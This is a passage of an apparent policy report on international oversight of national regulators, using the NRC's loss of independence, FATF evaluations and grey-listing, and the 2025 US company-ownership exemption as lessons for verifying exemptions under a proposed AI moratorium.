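Energy Department officials also sit on a board that steers the NRC's reforms. Adam Blake, DOGE's representative at the NRC, acts as a link between the two agencies. Three people told Camacho anonymously that at a White House meeting in mid-2025, the president's personnel director made clear to Caputo that the energy secretary was in charge. Two Energy Department officials said Blake had not told commissioners how to vote on any specific matter.

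Accounts of another meeting differ. David Wright, then the NRC's chair, told a Senate committee in September 2025 that an Energy Department adviser had expected the NRC to "sort of rubber-stamp" reactor designs approved by the energy and defence departments, and that he had refused. Another person familiar with the meeting told Camacho anonymously that the adviser had only proposed that the agencies review designs at the same time. The NRC adopted a version of that idea in January 2026, when it let its staff observe the departments' reviews and ask questions.

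### Speed and independence

The administration says the old regulatory system stifled nuclear power for decades and that its changes will get plants built sooner. It has a good case that licensing was too slow. Congress had already ordered the NRC to speed up in the 2024 ADVANCE Act, and the NRC's independent inspector general warned that applying rules written for large reactors to small ones can cause needless delay and cost. The Energy Innovation Reform Project's *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (2026) recommends abolishing mandatory hearings and limiting the expert advisory committee to novel and high-risk issues, but it also recommends keeping enough staff in key offices.

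White House review also has a democratic justification, since voters can hold a president responsible for an agency's rules more easily than they can five commissioners with fixed terms.

Critics reply that the NRC has lost the independence that made its judgements credible. Allison Macfarlane, who chaired it under President Obama, said politicians and industry were now influencing the regulator. Ed Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, said OIRA's reviews hide the NRC's deliberations, so the public cannot know how much political influence it is under. Three current officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC makes major decisions only with the consent of the White House or the Energy Department, and sometimes at their direction.

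The critics are right about the NRC's rules, because the president now has final authority over them. The evidence about individual licences is weaker. It rests mostly on anonymous accounts, and none of Camacho's sources pointed to a reactor that the NRC had licensed against its experts' advice. But a government that controls the rules may not need to interfere with licences, as Russia's decree on leased aircraft showed.

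Faster licensing also does not depend on White House control. A rule on fusion energy that the commissioners were ready to publish in May 2025 was still with OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, the following February. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) wants both faster licensing and an independent NRC, and argues that independence sustains the reputation of American nuclear exports. Independence would likewise sustain the reputation of an AI regulator whose exemptions other countries had to accept.

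### The 2026 review meeting

Parties to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, adopted in 1994 after the Chernobyl disaster, are reviewed about every three years, more often than most IRRS hosts choose to be. Each party submits a national report, answers other parties' written questions and defends the report before a group of countries. Article 8 requires parties to separate their regulators effectively from bodies that promote nuclear energy, so the treaty bears directly on the NRC. But the Canadian regulator, CNSC (2026), describes the treaty as an "incentive instrument" with no enforcement mechanism of its own.

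National reports for the April 2026 meeting were due on 1 September 2025, after both executive orders and Hanson's dismissal, so the timing was very good for a review of the NRC's independence.

The NRC, however, prepares the American report itself. The report's section on independence states that legislation "ensures the effective independence of the NRC" and cites the limits on removing commissioners, but it does not mention that the president had removed one in June. It does describe the February order on White House review and adds that the NRC was "currently evaluating" it.

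Other governments had the report months before the meeting. The NRC published it only in May 2026, after the meeting was over.

Governments may have asked about these changes in private. The parties exchanged 5,481 written questions, according to the Convention on Nuclear Safety's *Summary Report* (2026). The French regulator, ASNR, sent questions to more than 80 countries, and its president met the head of the NRC on the sidelines, according to ASNR's *10th Review Meeting of the IAEA Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). The NRC has published its answers after earlier meetings, but it didn't publish those on its 2022 report until February 2024. As of July 2026, the list in the NRC's *United States of America National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* included no answers on the new report.

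The meeting's public documents contain almost nothing on the subject. The summary report names the United States only in the list of countries that attended, and mentions regulatory independence once, in a remark about stable funding. Twenty-six EU countries and the European atomic energy community, Euratom, invoked Article 8 in a joint statement, EEAS's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), but against Russia, for preventing Ukraine's regulator from overseeing the occupied Zaporizhzhia power plant.

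The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, opened the meeting by asking delegates to focus on technical matters and raise geopolitical disputes elsewhere. The IAEA does not seem to have commented publicly on the changes at the NRC.

Governments may have stayed silent because they thought that the NRC still regulated well, or that it was reasonable for a president to supervise an agency's rules. They may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the United States while a war was endangering reactors in Ukraine. A rival state could not tell from the public record which reason mattered most, so it could not treat the silence as approval.

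### Compulsory and invited reviews

EU law is stricter than the IAEA and requires every member state to invite an international peer review of its nuclear regulator at least once every ten years. Lithuania, for example, scheduled a full-scope IRRS mission for May 2026, according to VATESI's *IAEA IRRS mission to Lithuania is planned for May 2026* (2025). The US government spent years evaluating whether to host a mission, which a similar law would have prevented.

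The reviews required by the law still would not have caught the changes at the NRC in time. If the law had applied to the United States since the 2010 mission, a second mission would have been due by 2020 and would probably have again found the NRC independent. Trump signed the first order five years later, and the next mission would not have been due until 2030.

China hosted an IRRS mission in 2025 at its own invitation. Other governments therefore have a more recent outside review of China's nuclear regulator than of America's, even though the Chinese regulator is not independent. The invitation is evidence of some openness, but China chose the timing.

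More frequent reviews would solve only part of the problem. The convention holds reviews every three years, and the latest happened to come just after the most important changes of 2025, but it produced no public finding about them. If Trump had signed the orders a few months later, the NRC could have left them out of its report, and the next review meeting is not until April 2029.

An AI moratorium could instead require a government to notify the other parties within days if it dismissed a senior regulator, gave a ministry power over the regulator's decisions or changed the rules for exemptions. Any of these events could trigger a mandatory information request like ICAO's, followed by a visit if the answers were poor. State B would have learned of Hanson's dismissal from the news anyway, but it would need the visit to find out whether the officials who examine exemptions had since started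 asking a ministry for permission.

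## How the FATF evaluates countries and what its grey list costs them

Unlike the IAEA, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) attaches a penalty to a poor review. It publicly lists the countries whose defences against money laundering and terrorist financing are weakest, and banks elsewhere then treat business with those countries as riskier.

FATF (2026) lists 38 member countries, including Russia, whose membership it has suspended. Nine regional bodies evaluate most other countries against the same standards, so the system covers more than 200 countries and territories.

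### How an evaluation runs

The country and the FATF's staff agree on a timetable at least 18 months before the meeting that will debate the report, according to the procedures in FATF (2024). Seven months before the assessors arrive, the country describes how it has changed its laws since its last evaluation and what it thinks its main risks are. The burden of proof is on the country, as in an ICAO audit, though it may black out parts of the documents it hands over.

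The team usually has five or six assessors, mostly officials from other member countries, with at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. Three reviewers from different countries check the team's work.

The FATF also invites its members to report how well the country under review has cooperated with their own investigators and to suggest issues for the assessors to raise. This would be useful to State B, which could ask the assessors to examine how State A grants exemptions. But the country under review sees the feedback and can reply to it, so B would have to show A what it suspected.

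Before the visit, the assessors write a note on which subjects they will examine closely and which they will treat lightly. They try to agree on it with the country, but they make the final decision. Japan, by contrast, could leave whole subjects out of its nuclear reviews.

The visit usually involves about two weeks of interviews with officials and private firms, according to the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026). The interviews with firms are a useful check, since a bank's compliance officer knows whether the supervisor ever visits. The assessors were in the United States from 9 to 27 March 2026, according to Pycraft's *FATF US evaluation 2026* (2026).

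The assessors then write a draft, and the country comments on it. The reviewers check a second draft, and the assessors and the country meet to narrow their disagreements. Any remaining disputes go to the plenary, a meeting of FATF members held three times a year. The members can change ratings before they adopt the report. The FATF publishes the report after another check for consistency with reports on other countries.

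Members adopted the report on the United States in October 2026, and the FATF published it on 1 December. Its ratings describe the country as it was in March. A government can therefore weaken a rule as soon as the assessors leave and keep its good rating, at least until the next follow-up.

A government can't easily stop the report by delaying. The FATF's president can write to the responsible minister, and the FATF can defer the report and publicise the delay. If deferral is impractical, the assessors finish the report with the information they have. B would still get a report and could read the published findings without A's permission, but it could not check them against the evidence because drafts and working papers stay confidential.

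### Good rules and poor results

The assessors rate a country's laws separately from the results they produce, as the FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance* explains. To rate the laws, they compare the country's statutes, regulations and institutions with the FATF's 40 Recommendations. For each Recommendation, they rate the country compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, depending on whether its shortcomings are absent, minor, moderate or major.

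Assessors rate a country's results on 11 "immediate outcomes" as high, substantial, moderate or low. A low rating means the country barely achieves the outcome or doesn't achieve it at all. For example, one Recommendation requires a law that makes banks identify their customers. The related outcome is that banks actually take precautions in proportion to the risk and report suspicious transactions.

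Suppose a country's law lets its bank supervisor fine or close any bank that helps money launderers, but the supervisor has never done either. The country could still get a respectable score in an ICAO-style audit. The FATF's assessors would rate its supervision separately from its laws, and a good statute could not raise that rating.

FATF assessors must also consider a country's results in light of its main risks. Otherwise, a country could earn credit for investigations in low-risk areas, where convictions are easier to get. An AI regulator could build a similar record by refusing exemptions to small university laboratories while granting every exemption the largest company requested.

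Results are harder to judge than laws. Anyone can check whether a statute contains a clause, but two honest assessors may disagree about whether a country achieves an outcome "to a large extent" (a substantial rating) or "to some extent" (a moderate one). Assessors also can't count the crimes that a supervisor prevented. The ratings most informative to B are therefore also the easiest for A to dispute.

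For AI exemptions, one outcome to assess might be whether exempted training runs stay within their permits. Assessors would need evidence from the data centres to rate this, and evaluations modelled on the FATF's would not collect it.

### The rules since 2024

The FATF's fifth round of evaluations began in 2024. It now evaluates members every six years, whereas earlier rounds took ten years on average. The plenary normally debates two or three reports at each meeting, or six to nine a year, so it can cover 38 members in roughly four to six years. That is far faster than ICAO's recent pace. The FATF requires every member to supply experts as staff, and it will charge members that have not contributed their share by June 2031.

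The other major change is that, after the report, countries receive a list of key recommended actions and have three years to complete them. Countries that fail automatically face measures that can include a public statement of the FATF's concerns (FATF, 2022).

Belgium and Malaysia were the first countries to go through the new process, and the FATF published their reports in December 2025. Its plenary adopted reports on Austria, Italy and Singapore the following February (FATF, 2026) and on Canada and Türkiye in June (FATF, 2026). The American report followed in October. The earliest three-year deadlines fall around the end of 2028, so it is too soon to know how strictly the FATF will enforce them.

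### One country and four thresholds

A country that gets a poor report can be referred to the International Co-operation Review Group, the FATF body that prepares the lists. The Institute for Financial Integrity gives four thresholds, and meeting any one of them qualifies a country for referral.

Suppose the laws of a country called Norland comply fully or largely with 28 of the 40 Recommendations and fall short on 12, including two of the six that the FATF considers most important. These six require a country to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, freeze terrorists' assets, and make banks check their customers, keep records and report suspicions. For results, Norland gets two ratings of "substantial", eight of "moderate" and one of "low".

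| Threshold for referral | Norland's result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| At least 20 of the 40 Recommendations rated partially compliant or non-compliant | 12 | No |
| At least 3 of the 6 most important Recommendations rated partially compliant or non-compliant | 2 | No |
| At least 9 of the 11 outcomes rated moderate or low, including at least 2 low | 9, including 1 low | No |
| At least 6 of the 11 outcomes rated low | 1 | No |

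Norland avoids referral by a single grade. If the plenary lowers one moderate rating to low, Norland has nine weak outcomes, two of them rated low, which is enough for referral. If the plenary also raises another moderate rating to substantial, only eight weak outcomes remain and Norland again avoids referral. Its government therefore has a strong reason to lobby other members over a single rating.

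Even if Norland's laws complied with all 40 Recommendations, it could still qualify for referral because of its poor results, which is the right outcome for a country that ignores its own rules.

Under these thresholds, though, a country can do one thing very badly and stay off the grey list. In 2026 the United States got a low rating for the transparency of company ownership, after exempting its own companies from reporting their owners. It got another for supervising professions such as lawyers and estate agents. But its ratings for the other nine outcomes were high or substantial, and it complied fully or largely with 30 Recommendations, as Pycraft reports. The FATF put it under enhanced follow-up, which means closer monitoring, but not on the grey list. Under similar thresholds, a country whose AI regulator did everything well except judge exemptions would pass comfortably.

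The FATF may review a country that meets a threshold, and it gives the country time to improve before deciding whether to list it. Since October 2024 it has given priority to reviewing its own members, high-income countries, and countries with financial assets above $10 billion (FATF, 2024). It normally does not review the least developed countries unless they pose a significant risk, and it may give those it does review two years to improve. Norland would get one year if it has a sizeable banking system. If it made too little progress, the plenary would put it on the grey list.

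In practice the wait is longer. The FATF listed Kuwait, Papua New Guinea, Iraq, and Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2026, between 17 and 20 months after their reports were adopted. With a wait that long, state A's exempted project might end before the FATF listed the state.

### The grey list and the black list

The grey list names countries that have promised to fix serious weaknesses under an agreed action plan. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco left it in October 2026, and 18 countries and territories remain. Before removing a country, the FATF sends a team to check that the reforms have begun and that the government is likely to sustain them. Côte d'Ivoire took two years to reach that stage, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo took four.

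Some countries stay much longer. Haiti has been on the list since June 2021 and Cameroon since June 2023, and both have missed all their deadlines. In October 2026 the FATF warned Vietnam that it would consider further steps if the country made no tangible improvements by the next plenary, according to *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finanssivalvonta, the Finnish financial regulator.

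The black list contains only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to make their banks examine business with Myanmar more closely. It urges countries to end their banks' relationships with North Korean banks and close any local branches of those banks. It also calls for countermeasures against Iran, such as restrictions on new branches of Iranian banks.

Iran has left most of its action plan undone since 2016. It has taken some steps, including ratifying two UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing, but with reservations that the FATF considers too broad. The black list has not made Iran or North Korea comply, perhaps because other sanctions had already cut both countries off from much of the world's banking system. ICAO's warning to Russia about leased aircraft had the same weakness.

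### How banks turn a listing into a cost

According to FATF (2026), the FATF asks governments only to take its grey list into account when they assess risks, and its standards do not call for cutting off whole classes of customers. It also does not ask banks to make extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries. The costs to those countries come from how other governments and banks use the list.

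After the October 2026 plenary, FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, told American financial institutions to consider the FATF's position on listed countries when reviewing their policies, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026). The European Union goes further and generally adds grey-listed countries from outside the EU to its own list of high-risk countries. EU law then requires banks to apply stricter checks.

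For a bank in a listed country, this might begin when the European bank that handles its euro payments writes to ask where the local bank's customers get their money and who owns the companies that receive it. Answering these questions and checking the answers take time. If the account earns too little to justify the work, the European bank may close it, and an exporter in the listed country then has to wait longer for payment or pay another bank more.

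Like Thailand's airlines, local businesses therefore have a reason to press for reform. In its *FACT Sheets*, the FACT Coalition, an American group that campaigns for financial transparency, calls banks "unofficial market enforcers" of the FATF's findings.

Banks enforce the list largely out of self-interest, because their own regulators can fine them heavily for handling criminal money. An AI moratorium would not start with enforcers like these. A chip supplier would lose sales by refusing a customer in state A, and it would face no legal risk from A's doubtful exemption unless another government created one.

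### How much a listing costs

The best-known estimate comes from *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper covering 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Capital inflows were lower by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was on the grey list, after controlling for other economic factors selected with a machine-learning method.

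The percentage is a share of GDP, not of the inflows themselves, so a country with a GDP of $100 billion would receive $7.6 billion less foreign money in a year. Kida and Paetzold also estimated falls of 3.0% of GDP in direct investment, 2.9% in purchases of shares and bonds, and 3.6% in other investment, which includes bank loans. These add up to more than 7.6% because each was estimated separately.

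The result is large enough to warrant some suspicion, because many developing countries receive less than 7.6% of GDP from abroad in an ordinary year. The FATF also does not grey-list countries at random. A government that neglects its bank supervisors may deter investors in other ways, such as corruption or weak courts, and statistical controls capture these only partly. The study is good evidence that grey-listed countries attract less capital, but weaker evidence that the listing causes the whole difference.

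Data on payments between banks suggest a smaller effect. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016), in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows*, used records from SWIFT, the network banks use to send one another payment instructions. They found that countries added to the grey list received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad, while the number they sent did not change. This measure is narrower because it counts payments and not their value, but it more closely reflects banks' decisions about listed countries.

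*Bank secrecy in offshore centres and capital flows* (Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro, 2017), however, found that international bank flows to a country did not generally fall after the FATF listed it. One possible reason is that a listing also shows customers where controls are lax. Some customers want lax controls, and their money might replace what more cautious customers withdraw.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover different periods and kinds of money, and the FATF has changed its lists over the years. Banks may also cut their business with a country when a bad evaluation comes out, long before the formal listing. A comparison of the months before and after the listing would then miss much of the damage. A listing probably costs most countries something, but the estimate of 7.6% of GDP is too uncertain to use as a forecast.

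Governments seem to fear the list in any case. In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, the political scientist Julia Morse (2019) collected data on when countries made terrorist financing a crime. She found that listed countries were more likely to adopt the laws the FATF wanted, and that the pressure worked best on those that depended most on international finance. One would expect this pattern if banks were enforcing the list.

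Morse's evidence concerns laws, however, and passing a law is easier than enforcing it. A listed country might adopt every statute on its action plan and then prosecute nobody. The same could happen under a moratorium if A responded to pressure with stricter rules on exemptions but kept approving the same projects.

### South Africa, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates

South Africa shows that good laws are not always enough to avoid a listing. The FATF plenary discussed the country's evaluation in June 2021, and parliament passed two laws in late 2022 that corrected many of the legal faults. The FATF still put South Africa on the grey list in February 2023. Most of the 22 items in its action plan required it to show changes in practice, such as a lasting increase in investigations of serious money laundering. South Africa left the list in October 2025, along with Nigeria, Mozambique and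 Burkina Faso, according to Plenitude Consulting's *FATF Concludes Fourth Plenary Under Mexican Presidency* (2025).

The threat of a listing may have mattered as much as the listing itself. South Africa did much of its legal work in the twenty months between the debate on its evaluation and the decision to list it. But the prosecutions came after the listing, when South Africa needed them to get off the list. The EU also used the threat of a ban, without imposing one, to put pressure on Thai Airways in 2015.

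Pakistan spent longer on the list, from June 2018 to October 2022, and had to complete 34 items under two action plans. By June 2021 it had finished 26 of the 27 items in the first plan, but that month the FATF kept it on the list and gave it the second. Pakistan's foreign minister questioned whether the FATF was a technical body or a political one. In July 2021 India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told members of India's ruling party that Pakistan was on the grey list because of India's efforts.

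That remark gave Pakistan its best evidence of bias, but it does not show that the findings were wrong. India had a political motive to press the matter, just as Ireland's allies had one to report Russia's aircraft to ICAO, but Pakistan had real weaknesses in prosecuting people who financed terrorism. While Pakistan was on the list, its courts convicted leaders of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba of financing terrorism. Even when a rival's pressure leads to a correct result, the country that loses may distrust the process.

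The United Arab Emirates (UAE) got off the list much faster. The FATF added it in March 2022 and removed it in February 2024. Critics thought this was too soon, because Dubai remained a popular place to hide money and Russians had moved large sums there since the invasion of Ukraine. In April 2024 the European Parliament rejected a proposal to take the UAE off the EU's own high-risk list, and the country stayed on that list for more than another year.

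The Institute for Financial Integrity, on the other hand, uses the UAE as a case study of a successful exit. A rich government can hire investigators and build new agencies quickly, so a fast exit doesn't by itself show favouritism. The European Parliament's vote also came from politicians, not assessors. But the FATF decides whether a country has completed its plan mainly by checking the items on it, and a country can complete every item while plenty of criminal money still passes through it.

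### Whether the FATF treats countries equally

None of the 18 countries and territories on the grey list in late 2026 is a member of the FATF. Several, such as Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen, are among the world's poorest. At first sight, this supports the charge that powerful countries write rules that weak ones are punished for breaking.

The FATF answers that every country faces the same standards and thresholds. Its procedures commit it to "a level playing field" and to equal treatment. It also decides by consensus, so no single government can put an enemy on the list. Membership has not always protected countries, since South Africa and Türkiye were both members when the FATF grey-listed them. The list has also included wealthy countries such as Monaco and the UAE.

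Poor countries also tend to have weaker police, courts and regulators, so even a fair process would list many of them. A better test of bias would be whether the FATF treated countries with similar ratings alike. The most suspicious cases would be those like Norland's, where one grade decided the outcome.

Treating countries equally is still not the same as protecting the financial system, because a small country with no effective police may handle less criminal money than a well-run financial centre with one large gap in its rules. The FATF partly accepted this in October 2024, when it changed its criteria to focus on larger and richer countries. It expected the change to halve the number of countries it would list in the coming round that had little administrative capacity.

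Tom Keatinge of the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, wanted the FATF to go further and apply higher standards to the international financial centres that help move illicit money around the world, according to RUSI's *FATF Unveils New ‘Gray List’ Criteria, Easing Pressure on Poorer Countries* (2024). An AI moratorium would similarly need higher standards for countries with many advanced chips, because a bad exemption in the United States or China would matter far more than a dozen in countries with few. But those two countries would also have the most influence over the thresholds.

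### Russia, suspended but not listed

The FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, exactly a year after the invasion of Ukraine. It said Russia's actions went against the principles of international cooperation on which the FATF depends. The suspension was still in force in June 2026. Russia must still follow the FATF's standards and remains a member of the Eurasian Group, the regional body that covers several former Soviet states, China and India.

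Ukraine has repeatedly asked the FATF to add Russia to its black list, citing Russia's dealings with Iran and North Korea and its efforts to evade sanctions. The FATF has not put Russia on the black list or the grey list. Banks in countries without sanctions against Russia therefore have no FATF listing to consider when deciding whether to do business in Russia.

One obstacle to listing Russia is its previous evaluation, published in 2019, which gave it ratings far better than those that trigger a listing. The FATF has not replaced those ratings. ICAO's audit score for Russia was just as slow to change, but ICAO did not need another audit to issue its warning about the leased aircraft. The FATF's thresholds depend on the ratings in the last evaluation, so they are poorly suited to cases where a capable government suddenly changes its policy.

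Politics is probably another obstacle to listing Russia. The FATF works by consensus, so China, India and other members that have stayed on reasonable terms with Russia would have to accept the listing. Ukraine's allies cannot list Russia on their own, just as India alone cannot list Pakistan.

Russia and Ukraine can therefore both accuse the FATF of inconsistency. Russia can correctly say that it lost its membership because of a war rather than its bank supervision. Ukraine can say that the FATF acted against Russia for political reasons, then used technical rules to justify refusing a serious penalty. The FATF's best defence is that membership depends on cooperation between governments, while the lists are supposed to inform banks about financial crime. If it listed Russia because of the invasion, banks would have less reason to trust its listings of other countries.

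Consensus would create a more direct problem for an AI moratorium, because State A would be a member of any body that reviewed its regulator and would have a say in whether that body listed it. Excluding A from the decision would solve this, but A might then refuse to join.

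## The United States company-ownership exemption of 2025

In March 2025 the United States exempted almost every company from a reporting rule that had improved its FATF rating a year earlier. State B fears that a powerful government will similarly adopt a rule that an international standard requires, then use its own exemption power to make the rule ineffective. The FATF objected, but its report came out twenty months after the exemption took effect.

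### Why investigators want to know who owns a company

Under the FATF's Recommendation 24, countries should make sure that their authorities can quickly identify a company's beneficial owners. These are the people who ultimately own or control the company, whether or not their names appear on the paperwork.

Suppose detectives trace a bribe to a Delaware company's bank account. The state's records list only an agent who sets up companies for a living, and the agent's client is another company, registered abroad. Each further layer may require a request to another government and months of waiting, while the money can be moved again in an afternoon. A register of owners would give the detectives a name to start with, though the name might be false if nobody checked it.

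American companies are formed under state law, and the states generally don't ask who the real owners are. FATF's *MER United States 2016 Executive Summary* (2016) lists the lack of timely access to ownership information among the country's "fundamental gaps". The assessors rated the United States non-compliant with Recommendation 24, the lowest grade. FATF's *United States' measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2016) records that they also gave it the lowest grade for its results on ownership.

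### What the criticism contributed to the law

Congress enacted the Corporate Transparency Act on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, overriding President Trump's veto. The Act required many companies to report their owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime unit. It exempted 23 categories of entity, largely because they were already regulated or gave similar information to another authority.

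There is some evidence that the FATF's criticism helped. In *Financial Action Task Force Report Recognizes US Anti-Money Laundering*, a press release on the 2016 evaluation, the Department of Justice used the criticism to argue for ownership legislation and complained that the country lagged behind its partners without it. Congress also listed bringing the United States into compliance with international standards against money laundering among its reasons in the Act.

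But that reason appears alongside national security and the needs of law enforcement, which might have been enough without it. Four years passed between the evaluation and the Act. It is hard to infer anyone's motives from the final vote, because members were voting on an enormous defence bill. The FATF probably helped people who already wanted the law.

### An upgrade in the first three months

FinCEN's reporting rule took effect on 1 January 2024 and gave existing companies a year to file. That March, the FATF raised the US rating for Recommendation 24 from non-compliant to largely compliant (FATF, *United States' progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering*, 2024). It had not reassessed the rating in any of the six previous follow-up reports (FATF, *United States*, 2024).

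The upgrade was due partly to the Act and partly to an older rule that makes banks identify the owners of companies that open accounts, according to Money Laundering News' *FATF Re-Rates United States as Largely Compliant with Beneficial Ownership Recommendation* (2024). Most existing companies still had nine months to file, so the FATF could not yet know how well the register would work. It could still upgrade the rating because it rates laws separately from results.

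| Year | Recommendation 24 (the law) | Ownership transparency (the results) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Non-compliant | Low |
| 2024 | Largely compliant | Not re-rated |
| 2026 | Partially compliant | Low |

### How the Treasury made the exemption

Opponents of the Act sued, and in December 2024 a federal judge in Texas blocked it nationwide. The Supreme Court put that order on hold in January 2025. On 18 February, a Texas court lifted the last nationwide order against the reporting rule, according to FinCEN's *Beneficial Ownership Information Reporting Requirement Revision and Deadline Extension* (2025). The government could then enforce the law, but twelve days later the Treasury announced that it would not do so against American citizens or companies.

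FinCEN's interim rule followed on 26 March and took effect the same day, before the public could comment. It exempted every company formed in the United States. Foreign companies registered to do business there still had to report, but they no longer had to name owners who were US persons. A foreign company owned entirely by US persons therefore files a report that names no owners.

Congress originally expected the Act to cover 32 million companies, according to Davis Polk's *FinCEN eliminates beneficial ownership reporting requirements for U.S. companies and persons*, and FinCEN now expects it to cover 28,000, less than 0.1% of that number. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the exemption applied to more than 99% of the entities that previously had to report. The FATF's lower figure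 of 11,667 foreign companies is FinCEN's estimate of how many would report in an average year, so it is not comparable with the total of 32 million.

The Treasury granted the exemption under a power that Congress had given it. To use that power, the treasury secretary had to determine that reports from the exempted companies would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to investigators. The attorney general and the homeland security secretary had to agree in writing.

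These conditions were weaker than they look, because all three officials belonged to the president's cabinet, and on 31 January the president had ordered agencies to cut the cost of regulation. FinCEN openly attributed its reassessment to the change of administration. If state A's law required two other ministers to approve each AI exemption, their approval should not reassure B much.

### Whether the savings justified it

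The Treasury's main reason was the cost to small businesses. FinCEN had estimated that companies would spend $21.7 billion on their first reports in the first year, and it expected the exemption to save about $9 billion a year after that. Most of that total comes from small costs to millions of companies. FinCEN estimated that a first report would cost about $82 for a company with a simple ownership structure and about $2,600 for one with a complex structure.

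The Treasury also argued that most small businesses are legitimate, that foreign companies pose greater risks, and that banks would still have to identify the owners of companies that open accounts. These are reasonable points, and a register can cost more than it is worth. But FinCEN did not estimate what investigators would lose, saying it had not yet been able to do the necessary analysis. It acknowledged that the exemption could create risks of illicit finance.

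FinCEN supported its claim about foreign companies by citing a FATF study in which most cases involving shell companies included a company in a foreign jurisdiction. The study is weak evidence that American companies are safer, because it drew on cases from many countries, and an American shell company would count as foreign in a case from Europe.

A foreigner can also easily avoid reporting by forming an American company, as some commenters on the rule pointed out. FinCEN did not change the rule to prevent this, according to Haynes Boone's *FinCEN Finalizes Rule Limiting Ownership Reporting Requirements to Foreign Filers*. The checks by banks only partly make up for this, because a company that owns a house in Miami may bank abroad.

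Prosecutors and some conservatives objected, as did transparency campaigners. FACT Coalition's *Criminals Get Free Pass in Treasury's Rule Rolling Back Protections* quotes the head of the National District Attorneys Association, who called the register an "indispensable tool", and an adviser at CPAC, a conservative organisation, who thought the Treasury had struck the wrong balance. GAO recommended that the Treasury work out how to address the risks the exemption created. The Treasury disagreed, and GAO stood by its advice in *Beneficial Ownership Exemptions*.

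### The final rule and the challenge from the states

FinCEN made the exemption permanent on 11 August 2026. In the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called it "a victory for common sense and American small businesses". Davis Polk points out that a later administration could still reverse the rule, but doubts that one would want to revive such an unpopular requirement.

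FinCEN also plans to delete the information that Americans have already reported, which would make a reversal harder. American companies had filed about 15 million reports by March 2025, as Pycraft notes. FinCEN cites privacy and information security, and many commenters had asked for deletion. FinCEN needs permission from the National Archives, which took comments until 30 November and had announced no decision by 1 December.

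An AI moratorium would need a rule to stop governments from destroying an exemption's file once the project ended. Otherwise, auditors who arrived the following year would have little to examine. The treaty could require governments to keep every file until the auditors had seen it.

On 27 October 2026, twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in federal court in Oregon. They argue that the Treasury illegally repealed a law Congress enacted, according to Law360's *AGs Sue To Block Treasury Rule Ending Shell Co. Reporting*. They also asked the court to stop the deletion while it hears the case. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* notes that American companies remain exempt for now but might have to report again if the states win.

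The states have a serious argument. Congress wrote the Act mainly for American companies, and it is hard to believe that it meant the exemption clause to cover nearly all of them. But the Act may not survive. Bloomberg Law's *GOP State Officials Urge High Court Corporate Disclosure Review* (2026) reported that in June 2026 more than two dozen Republican attorneys general asked the Supreme Court to hear a case against the Act's constitutionality, arguing that regulating companies is a power that belongs to the states.

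Senator Jim Banks, Representative Warren Davidson and 85 colleagues in Congress urged FinCEN to go further by deleting the data and hurrying the final rule, according to NFIB, a small-business lobby that wants Congress to repeal the Act. Many legislators thus sided with the executive, and the resistance came from the states. A moratorium's drafters may not be able to rely on a legislature to defend its own law against the executive.

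### The FATF's verdict in 2026

The FATF's assessors visited in March 2026, when the exemption was a year old. Pycraft reports that they found the United States "did not demonstrate" that the narrower rule was proportionate to the risks. They acknowledged that American investigators can identify owners in complex cases, but found that the investigators could not do so systematically because the information was too scattered and slow to obtain.

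The FATF lowered the rating for Recommendation 24 by one grade, to partially compliant, and again rated the results low. It told the United States to remove the exemption for US persons and to make sure federal authorities can promptly find out who owns American companies. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which reviews countries' tax transparency, had made a similar request in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OECD Asks US for Progress on Beneficial Ownership Information* (2026).

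This part of the FATF's work is encouraging for B. The assessors identified an exemption that a founding member had granted itself, rejected the reasons for it and published their conclusion. Auditors of AI exemptions would have a harder task, because FinCEN had published its exemption and reasons in the government's official journal, while a government might never publish a permit for one laboratory.

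The 2024 rating was less useful. The FATF had planned no further check before the new evaluation, so the United States kept its "largely compliant" rating for twenty months after it had exempted nearly all the companies concerned. A moratorium could avoid this by suspending a country's rating whenever the country widens its exemptions, until auditors have reviewed the change.

The prospect of losing the rating did not stop the Treasury either. FinCEN issued the final rule after the assessors' visit and two months before the FATF's members met to adopt the report. The Treasury may have expected the penalty to be small, and it was, since the United States got closer monitoring but stayed off the grey list. Even a listing might have harmed the United States less than it harms other countries, because few foreign banks can do without American ones.

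The Treasury announced in November that the FATF had recognised the effectiveness of the American system. That was a fair description of nine of the eleven outcomes, but not of ownership. The public could not read the findings on ownership until December.

The United States has three years, until late 2029, to carry out the FATF's recommendations, and President Trump's term ends before that deadline. If FinCEN has deleted the 15 million reports by then, a new administration that wanted to comply would have to ask the companies for them again.

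## A proposal to certify national AI regulators

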